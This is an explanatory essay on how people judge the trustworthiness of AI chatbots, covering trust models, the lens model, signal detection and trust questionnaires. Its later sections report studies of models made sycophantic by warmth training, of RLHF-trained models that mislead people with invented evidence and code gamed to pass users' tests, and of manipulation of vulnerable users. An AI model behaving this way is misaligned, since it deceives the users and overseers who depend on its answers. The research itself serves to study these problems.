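Philosophers who think that people can rely on machines but not trust them would reject all these accounts. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) follows Annette Baier in holding that trust requires good will, and Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, follow Katherine Hawley in holding that it requires a commitment. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, adds that something must be capable of being trusted to be worthy of trust. This threatens the TrAM, because if chatbots are not capable of being trusted, they have no actual trustworthiness for Anna to assess.

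In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that having a function is enough to create obligations. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and an AI system likewise ought to perform its function. They discuss Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. Others can predict that he will bring them, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed them any. Kelp and Simion argue that if trust depends on what others ought to do, then people can trust AI.

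Critics of Kelp and Simion point to YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. This reply is consistent, but it is of little help to a viewer who wants to be well informed. The TrAM has an advantage here because it defines trustworthiness relative to a person's own standards, which the recommender would fail to meet for this viewer.

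Most of the TrAM would still hold if the philosophers were right. We could replace "trustworthy" with "fit to rely on" and keep the system's characteristics, the standards, the cues and the four conditions for accuracy. Anna could still be right or wrong about whether the chatbot gives good advice on rashes. The trust threshold would become a threshold for willingness to rely on the system. Benevolence would have to belong to the company, as it partly does in Singh and Mayer's account, and only the people behind the software could betray Anna.

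### Right by luck, wrong for good reasons

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. An assessment is accurate if perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. It is justified if the trustor made appropriate use of the available cues they detected. An assessment of the skin-cancer classifier could have either property without the other.

Suppose a man with dark skin reads the manual carefully and finds an overall accuracy of 93.5%. The company has published no separate figures for different skin colours, and he has no reason to think skin colour matters. He concludes that the system meets his standard of 90%. His assessment is justified but inaccurate, because the system is only 80% accurate for people with dark skin. If he had known that such systems often do worse on dark skin, the missing figures should have made him doubtful. Schlicker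 and colleagues warn against blaming people in his position for poor judgement when the remedy is to make the relevant cue available.

Suppose a woman with light skin never opens the manual, but decides that the system must be at least 90% accurate because she likes the company's logo. She is right, since it is 95% accurate for her, but her judgement is unjustified. She would have said the same about a 60% accurate system with the same logo, so her trust would also fail the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose.

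The reliabilist account leads to the same conclusion about the woman, but may not about the man. If manuals usually report only averages, and the averages often mislead people with dark skin, reading manuals is an unreliable way for him to judge. Although the man did nothing wrong with the information he had, Ferrario would have to call his credence unjustified. The TrAM's definition is more useful for deciding whether someone judged badly, and the reliabilist one for deciding whether to recommend their method. A researcher who recorded only whether each verdict was correct would rate the woman above the man.

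## How can the gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness be measured?

Researchers often say that people should have "calibrated trust" in AI, but they use the phrase in three ways. According to Schlicker and colleagues, some mean that perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. Others mean that a person's trust matches a characteristic of the system, usually its accuracy. Still others mean that the person accepts the system's correct outputs and rejects its incorrect ones.

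A person can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions about skin problems correctly. Anna correctly estimates its accuracy at 80%, while Ben estimates 50%. They then ask it the same five questions.

| Question about | The chatbot's answer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's foot | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hives | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
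| Cold sores | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Head lice | Right | Rejects | Accepts |
| Shingles | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |

Anna knows how good the chatbot is, but makes the right decision about only three of the five answers. Ben badly underrates it and gets all five decisions right, perhaps because he looks everything up. Visser and colleagues define overtrust as a behaviour, that of relying on a system when it would be wrong to. By their definition, Anna overtrusts the chatbot about shingles, although her overall opinion of it is exactly right.

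Comparing trust with accuracy is harder. If Anna rates her trust at 6 on a seven-point scale, nobody can say whether 6 is the right amount for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues object to definitions that match trust to a system characteristic, because it is unclear how the two could correspond and because such definitions skip the person's assessment of the system, which comes between them. They prefer to call a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness an accurate assessment. Experiments on reliance usually record whether people accept and reject the right outputs, which Schlicker and colleagues treat as behaviour that a good assessment should improve.

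*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains two properties of good trust that Lee and See described in addition to how well trust matches a system's capabilities. Resolution is how far a person's trust changes when the system's capabilities change, and specificity is how finely that trust distinguishes between contexts. Researchers can study both by checking whether people trust a better system more, or trust the same system more on the tasks it does well, without deciding what trust score a system deserves.

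### The lens model equation

Two people can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. The lens model equation, published by Tucker in 1964, helps to tell those reasons apart. To use it, a researcher might ask Anna to rate forty medical chatbots from a handful of cues, such as a published test score and the fluency of a sample answer. The researcher also needs a good estimate of how well each chatbot actually meets her standards. Two formulas then combine the same cues in a weighted sum. One predicts the chatbots' actual trustworthiness as closely as possible, and the other predicts Anna's ratings. The equation is

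rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

- rₐ, or achievement, is the correlation between Anna's ratings and the chatbots' actual trustworthiness.
- Rₑ, or predictability, is the correlation between actual trustworthiness and the predictions of the formula for it. It measures how much the cues could tell someone who gave each the best possible weight.
- Rₛ, or consistency, is the correlation between Anna's ratings and the predictions of the formula for her ratings. It is 1 if she applies the same weights every time.
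- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if Anna weighs the cues as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is above zero if Anna picks up something real that both formulas leave out, such as a cue the researcher forgot or a pattern that a weighted sum can't express.

In practice, C tends to be small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 and leave C out of their analysis. If C is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms.

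| Situation | Rₑ | Rₛ | G | rₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good cues, badly weighed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Good cues, well weighed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Poor cues, perfectly weighed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 |

If Anna has good cues but weighs them badly, teaching her to weigh them better could raise her achievement from 0.36 to 0.68. If she has only poor cues, she needs better information, because lessons in weighing them can't help and even perfect consistency would raise her achievement only from 0.27 to 0.30. A researcher who measured only achievement would find 0.36 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, and might recommend the same remedy for both.

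Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined almost 320,000 judgements from 259 tasks. Achievement averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81. The published version (2008), which covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, also reports fairly high average achievement. These averages may be too optimistic for AI, because matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but only 0.71 in tasks with more, and a chatbot's users can draw on many more than three.

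Inconsistency also lowers people's achievement considerably. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that a formula applying each judge's own weights consistently would have an average achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from lens model research that inconsistency usually limits people's judgements more than systematic bias does. With good cues and good weights, Anna could raise her achievement from 0.68 to 0.76 by writing down her weights and applying them consistently.

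### The equation and the four conditions

The equation is not part of the TrAM, so linking its terms to relevance, availability, detection and utilisation requires interpretation. Predictability seems to correspond to relevance and availability together. If the researcher includes only the cues that Anna could have seen, Rₑ will be low when those cues are weak, but also when the company has withheld the strong ones. Calculating Rₑ once with every known cue and once with only the available ones would show how much the unavailable cues add to predictability.

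Matching and consistency reflect what Anna does with the cues, but the equation can't separate detection from utilisation. A test score gets a weight of zero whether she never notices it or reads and dismisses it. If she notices it only on some days, her consistency falls. The researcher would need other evidence of what she saw, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest eye tracking.

The equation also depends on the researcher having listed the right cues. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which the experimenter gave people the cues with tasks in which people had to find or assess the cues themselves. The average C was 0.03 when people were given the cues and 0.13 when they were not, which suggests that people who looked for themselves used information the researchers had left out. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since Anna might be influenced by a news story or a friend's complaint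 that no researcher thought to record.

A formula can predict Anna's ratings well without describing how she thinks. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* criticises the usual regression version of the lens model for measuring the outcome of judgement and neglecting the process. Anna might look at one cue and turn to others only if it doesn't satisfy her, and a weighted sum could still fit her ratings quite closely. The weights are therefore best read as describing which cues her ratings follow.

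### What a correlation misses

Achievement is a correlation, so it measures whether Anna rates better systems higher than worse ones, but not whether her ratings are too high. Suppose she and Ben estimate how often three chatbots answer correctly.

| Actual accuracy | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 68% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 92% | 72% |

Anna's and Ben's estimates both have a correlation of 1 with the true values, though Anna overrates every chatbot by 12 percentage points. The simplest measure of this bias is the average estimate minus the average true value, which is +12 points for Anna and zero for Ben. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues use a related measure, the "calibration gap", which is the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's confidence in them.

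Ben has no bias on average, but he underestimates the differences between the chatbots. The best is 20 points more accurate than the worst, but he thinks the difference is only 4 points. In Lee and See's terms, his resolution is poor. Both kinds of error can lead to bad choices. If both want a chatbot that is right at least 75% of the time, Anna will wrongly approve the one with 70% accuracy, and Ben will wrongly reject the one with 80%. A study should therefore report the correlation, the average bias and how strongly the estimates respond to real differences.

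If an experiment shows people only one system, researchers can't calculate the correlation between perceived and actual trustworthiness across systems, because actual trustworthiness doesn't vary. They can still measure bias if they ask people to estimate something with a true value, such as the percentage of the system's answers that are correct, but not if they ask people to rate their trust on a seven-point scale.

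### Judging a system and judging an answer

A user who has judged a system still has to judge each answer, as Anna did with the advice about her rash. Her estimate of 80% was exactly right for the system as a whole, but she couldn't use it to identify which answers were wrong.

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure how well people judge single answers. The theory separates a judge's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from their criterion, which is the tendency to give one response rather than the other. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the theory alongside the lens model, but its judges are language models asked whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The same calculation works for people who decide whether to accept a chatbot's answers.

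Say that Anna and Ben each see 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |
| Ben | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 56 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Anna's d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80, and Ben's is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. They are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is half the sum of the same two z values, with the sign reversed. It comes to −1.24 for Anna, who accepts almost everything, and +0.42 for Ben, who is more reluctant.

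Anna makes far more correct decisions than Ben, but mostly because the chatbot is usually right and she usually accepts its answers. Someone who accepted every answer unread would also make 80 correct decisions. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of whether a person can spot the chatbot's mistakes, and it treats all wrong decisions as equally serious. In medicine, Anna's acceptance of 16 wrong answers might do more harm than Ben's rejection of 40 good ones.

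Language models can have the same problem when they act as judges. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had several models assess the same 600 loan applicants, half of whom were good risks. GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of the applicants and DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 48.3% and 52.5%. Both were close to chance, and only the approval rates showed that one was lenient and the other very strict.

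Sensitivity can also fall below zero, when a person accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Laubrock explains that a general tendency to accept or reject answers can't produce this result, because it affects right and wrong answers alike. The person must be treating signs of a wrong answer as signs of a right one. A user who took long answers as a sign of quality would make this mistake if the chatbot's wrong answers tended to be longer.

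*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers another way to separate how much a person relies on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. It counts how often the person followed the AI when the two disagreed, then reassigns that many acceptances to the cases where following the AI had the highest expected benefit. The improvement measures how much the person lost by choosing the wrong cases. Any further improvement from changing the number of acceptances measures the loss from relying too much or too little.

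A simplified version of this calculation works for Anna and Ben if the available information was good enough to identify every mistake. Ben accepted 44 answers and made 56 correct decisions. If all 44 answers had been right, he would have made 64 correct decisions, so he lost 8 by choosing badly and the remaining 36 by accepting too few. Anna accepted 92 answers and made 80 correct decisions. With the best choice of 92, she would have made 88, so she also lost 8 by choosing badly and the remaining 12 by accepting too many. The full framework also accounts for what the person would have decided without the AI, since rejecting a doubtful answer helps little if their own guess is worse.

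### Questionnaires

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most popular one for automation in 2000. People rate twelve statements, seven favourable to the system and five unfavourable, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers call it both the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Trust in Automation Scale, and at least one recent paper lists these as two separate instruments.

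Schlicker and colleagues criticize the scale because its items measure different things. "The system has integrity" measures perceived trustworthiness, and "I can trust the system" measures trust. "I am familiar with the system" measures neither, since a person could trust a completely unfamiliar system. If Anna's score rises after a month of using a chatbot, she may see it as more trustworthy, be more willing to depend on it, or just be more familiar with it. Schlicker and colleagues suspect this mixture contributed to an earlier finding that the scale can give biased results.

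Two recent studies tested the scale on AI. In one, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 Americans videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one of the two working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Jian and colleagues had assumed that the scale's twelve statements all measure one thing, with trust at one end and distrust at the other. This one-factor model fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.887 on the comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more counts as good, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952. On another index, where values should be below 0.06, the two-factor model improved the result from 0.157 to 0.103, which is still poor. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so the two are strongly but not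 perfectly opposed.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but interpreted them differently. Every statement in the distrust group is worded negatively, so the second factor may just reflect how people respond to negative wording. McGrath and colleagues consider a single overall score acceptable because people's answers to the twelve statements are consistent with one another. Neither study can show whether distrust is a separate attitude, as Visser and colleagues suggest. Researchers would need favourably worded statements about distrust, or unfavourably worded ones about trust, to find out. Until then, reporting both scores seems safer, since a reader can always combine them.

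In two of their studies, each with 270 participants, McGrath and colleagues described systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems. The scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system, though nobody had to use it. They then shortened the scale to three statements about whether people were confident in the AI, found it reliable, and could trust it. The short version worked about as well in a test on another 362 people, some of whom answered the full scale for comparison.

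The short version leaves out familiarity but still mixes trustworthiness with trust, since "reliable" describes the system and "I can trust" describes the user's attitude. People answered the three statements so similarly that the scale's internal consistency was 0.97 out of 1. This could mean the distinction matters more to researchers than to the people they study. The method could also explain the similarity, because someone reading a short description of an obviously good or bad system has little reason to answer the three statements differently.

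These studies show that people's scores respond to large differences in quality, but not that the scores are accurate, because a score of 5.2 has no true value to compare it with. If a participant gave the good system a 7 and the bad one a 5, those scores would support the scale's validity even though the participant greatly overtrusted the bad system.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend measuring perceived trustworthiness and trust separately, and they point to a questionnaire about managers that Mayer and Davis published in 1999. It measures perceived trustworthiness with statements such as "Top management is very capable of performing its job," and trust with statements about how much power employees would let managers have over their future and whether they wish they could keep an eye on those managers. The same approach would work for AI. A researcher could ask Anna how often she thinks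 the chatbot is right, and separately whether she would act on its advice without checking. Schlicker and colleagues also mention a proposal to measure trust by how much monitoring a person plans to give up.

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures only the perceived trustworthiness of language models (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*). Its eight items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. They tested it on 752 British users, who rated the chatbot they used most. The items come from TrustLLM, a framework that other researchers had used to test 16 language models on more than 30 datasets, so in principle one could compare users' ratings of a model's truthfulness or fairness with its test results. However, the answers to all eight items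 followed a single factor. Many users may form a general impression of their chatbot and apply it to everything, including matters such as legal compliance on which they have no evidence. The questionnaire also gives privacy the same weight for every user, whereas in the TrAM each user decides how much it matters.

Perceived and actual trustworthiness are easier to compare when both are measured on the same property. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked people how predictable a system seemed and tested whether they could predict what it would do. People who found the system more predictable tended to make more correct predictions, but the association was only moderate. In an earlier study, ratings of trust did not predict this kind of performance. The studies' methods differed too much for a firm comparison, but it makes sense that ratings of predictability would be more closely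 related to people's predictions than ratings of trust would be.

### If everything important is hidden

Critics could object that the TrAM is hard to test because nobody can observe its central quantities. Actual trustworthiness is hidden, perceived trustworthiness is in the trustor's head, and the trustor may be unable to state the standards that connect them. A defender of the model could therefore explain any result afterwards without having predicted it. If Anna trusts a bad chatbot, for example, the defender could say that she missed a cue, misread one or never had access to it, or that the chatbot is good by her standards after all.

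Schlicker and colleagues accept that their concepts are currently difficult to measure, but argue that they are still needed to understand how people judge trustworthiness. They say one purpose of their model is to encourage research that makes the concepts measurable. They also compare trustworthiness with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. Psychologists defined those traits, refined the definitions and built tests that measure them more or less reliably.

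The comparison is fair for a narrow property such as accuracy on rashes, which researchers can estimate by asking the chatbot enough questions and having dermatologists mark the answers. It is weaker for actual trustworthiness as a whole. An intelligence test scores everyone the same way, but in the TrAM the correct answer differs for each trustor and depends on standards the researcher also has to discover. Lens model studies already struggle with simpler cases. In one that Kaufmann and colleagues list, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the researchers treated a single other physician's judgement as the correct answer.

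Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by setting the standard themselves. They could tell participants that a chatbot is good enough if it answers 90% of a fixed set of questions correctly, and pay them for correct verdicts on forty chatbots whose scores the experimenters already know. One group would see each chatbot's result on a similar test, a second would have to open a faint link to see it, and a third would not have it. If the TrAM is right, the people who see the result should judge best. Those given the faint link should do worse only if they don't open it, and the experimenters can record whether they do. If people who open the link do no better than people who never had one, either the test result is a poor cue or they don't know how to use it. Experimenters can use the lens model equation to distinguish the two.

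## Which cues really indicate how good an AI system is, and can users see them?

The best cue to whether a chatbot can identify rashes is how often it has identified them correctly. Schlicker and colleagues count information about a system's performance on a task as a relevant cue and its brand's popularity as a less relevant one. Nobody seems to have measured all the common cues on the same set of chatbots, so any fuller ranking of cues is rough.

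| Cue, from most to least relevant | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results on the user's own kind of question | How often the system gets such questions right | The test may be old, or easier than real questions |
| Stated uncertainty, such as "I am not sure" | Which answers are likely to be wrong | The words may not follow the model's own confidence |
| Brand | The company's resources and record | One company's models can differ greatly |
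| Fluency, length and a confident tone | Whether the model can write about the subject at all | Models also write this way when they are wrong |
| Human-likeness | Little or nothing about ability | Any developer can add it |
| Warmth | Possibly a higher error rate | Users may take it as a good sign |

The independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Models' results vary so much between fields that the firm advises choosing a model based on the intended use rather than on general performance.

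Results on one kind of question also reveal less about a language model's other abilities than they would about a person's. Someone who is fussy about grammar can probably write a good sentence, and people reason the same way about chatbots. *Large language models don't behave like people*, an MIT article on research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, reports that the models don't fit this pattern.

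### What makes a cue warranted

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, ask which cues a company ought to show its users. Their model, MATCH, starts with the AI model's ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. The system communicates these attributes through three kinds of feature, which they call affordances: the output itself; transparency, which includes accuracy figures, explanations and documentation; and interaction, which covers the look of the interface and what users can do with it, such as customising the system. Users either examine the cues from these features carefully or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "experts approved it, so it must be good."

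Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the company uses the cue honestly, with no intention to deceive.
- **Relevance:** the cue reflects the model's ability, intentions or process.
- **Calibration:** the cue leads the intended users to a judgement that matches the attribute it reflects.

The calibration condition is more likely to hold if users are able and motivated to examine the cue carefully, or if the cue doesn't trigger an unfounded heuristic, such as the assumption that a system that explains itself must be capable.

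Because of this condition, the same cue can be warranted for one person and not for another. Liao and Sundar imagine HealthChecker, an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and has the patients' doctors check them. They also discuss people's tendency to think an AI is capable when it agrees with them. A doctor who finds that the app agrees with her own diagnoses has some evidence that it works, but a patient with no medical knowledge learns almost nothing when it confirms his guess.

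In the TrAM, a cue's relevance is separate from how well people use it, so an accuracy figure can be highly relevant even if most patients misread it. Under MATCH, the same figure would be unwarranted for those patients. The MATCH classification is more useful to a designer deciding what to put on the screen, and the TrAM's is more useful to a researcher trying to find out why patients misread the figure.

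MATCH also considers the company's honesty, which the TrAM's definition of relevance leaves out. But MATCH covers only trust in the underlying AI model, not in the company or brand, while the TrAM covers both. The TrAM also treats actual trustworthiness as relative to each trustor's standards. MATCH mostly treats it as a property of the model, although Liao and Sundar say that the standard for a sound process depends on the user.

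To discourage dishonest cues, Liao and Sundar borrow the idea of costly signals from evolutionary psychology. A signal is reliable if sending it demands too much of those who lack the quality it indicates. They want the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, audits and certification. Accuracy figures are among the most relevant cues, but they take less effort to present, which makes them among the easiest to fake.

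An expensive cue does not necessarily indicate a good system, because a rich company can pay for handsome documentation whether its chatbot is good or bad. A hard test designed by someone outside the company is a better signal, because a bad chatbot would have to improve to pass it. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

### Confidence that users do not see

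A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the words that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident the model is in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared this confidence with that of people who read the model's explanations.

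Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option. They gave a version of GPT-4o trivia questions, asked it whether each of its answers was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

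Steyvers and colleagues measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
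| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the TrAM's terms, each model contained a fairly relevant cue that was unavailable to the people reading its answers. The explanations they could read helped them only slightly. This may be partly because they lacked expertise, since experts might have found more mistakes in the same explanations. However, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% did no better than the rest at judging answers about it.

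People also thought the models were more accurate than they were, especially on the multiple-choice questions. But Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. A person with a good idea of how a chatbot performs on ordinary questions could still have overestimated the models' accuracy on this set.

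In the second experiment, 179 people read the model's answers, which were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and short ones 34.

People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure".

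Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. From the data they already had, they kept only the cases in which low confidence was worded as "not sure", medium confidence as "somewhat sure", and high confidence as "sure". In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment, even though the readers had received no training. In the full experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, so "I am not sure" was a relevant cue only in the selected cases.

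People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, a warning is probably more useful, since Anna could respond to "I am not sure" by asking a pharmacist.

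The three models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The multiple-choice and trivia questions had short answers, and Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to longer ones, such as a page of medical advice.

### Can warmth point the wrong way?

A warm reply might suggest that a chatbot's makers care about its users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. The researchers had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

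The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. On medical questions, their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The average increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a warm model that entertained the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

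To check whether any retraining would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

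These results show that adding warmth can make a given model worse, but not that the warmer chatbots on the market are worse than the colder ones, because a company with an excellent model may also train it to be friendly. Anna therefore can't learn much from warmth when choosing between two companies' chatbots. But if her usual chatbot suddenly becomes much more affectionate, she has a reason to check its answers more carefully, particularly when she is upset or has told it what she thinks the answer is.

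Most of the warm models did about as well as the original models on two popular tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company could make its chatbot less reliable in conversation without lowering its scores on those tests. Tests would be more informative if their questions were written the way users write, with feelings and mistaken guesses included.

### How training on approval can spoil a cue

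Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot can raise its score by being right more often or by producing whatever makes an answer look right.

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and quotes a source in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An answer with a quotation is about 88% likely to be right. Raters like quotations, so after training on their ratings, the chatbot includes one in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. An answer with a quotation is now only 71% likely to be right. The chatbot is as accurate as before, but quotations are now almost useless as a cue.

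Agreement with the user can become more common in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that a model trained to predict ratings can learn to score agreement highly, and that training a chatbot to score well with that model can make the chatbot agree more often, even with false claims.

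Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and they could see the model's argument and the full text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

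After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, though its correctness barely changed. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring method and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

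A later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on how much this experiment reveals about ordinary training. It examined the code and found that the program cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that scored the answers didn't see the stories at all. Under these conditions, a chatbot can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

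Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two scoring methods, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original experiment, the model's scores had risen as it became less accurate. This did not happen in the repeat with shortened stories, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

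In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut long texts during training. They also say they withheld the stories from the scoring model to imitate raters without time to check long documents.

The critics seem right that the original figures are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. But they measured only whether the answers became more accurate, and did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers. A chatbot's accuracy could rise from 49% to 72% while its remaining mistakes became harder to spot. The original result also remains plausible where the people approving the answers can't check them, as Anna can't when she clicks the thumbs-up button beneath medical advice.

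Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider feedback from users a different case from feedback from paid raters. Carroll's earlier paper with Williams and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), argues that training on users' approval rewards a model for manipulating the users who are vulnerable to it.

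Steyvers and colleagues suggest that approval training may also explain why a model's words don't match its confidence. People like detailed explanations, so training may produce them regardless of the model's confidence. Their second explanation is that once a model has written an answer, it continues with the text most likely to follow, which is usually a defence of that answer. Their study did not test either explanation.

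### How often models guess

Chatbots that write equally well can differ greatly in how they respond when they don't know the answer. The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests models on difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and allows them to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by taking the questions it failed to answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

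In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The difference matters even between models that know the same amount. Two chatbots might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%.

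| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent guesser | 70 | 18 | 12 | 80% |
| Rare guesser | 70 | 1 | 29 | 99% |

An answer from the second chatbot is much safer to act on. Anna would struggle to tell this from the prose, because the first chatbot's 18 wrong answers could be as fluent as its 70 right ones. She might prefer the first chatbot because it nearly always gives an answer. Whether a chatbot ever declines to answer is a more useful cue, but she would need to ask it many hard questions to learn how often it does.

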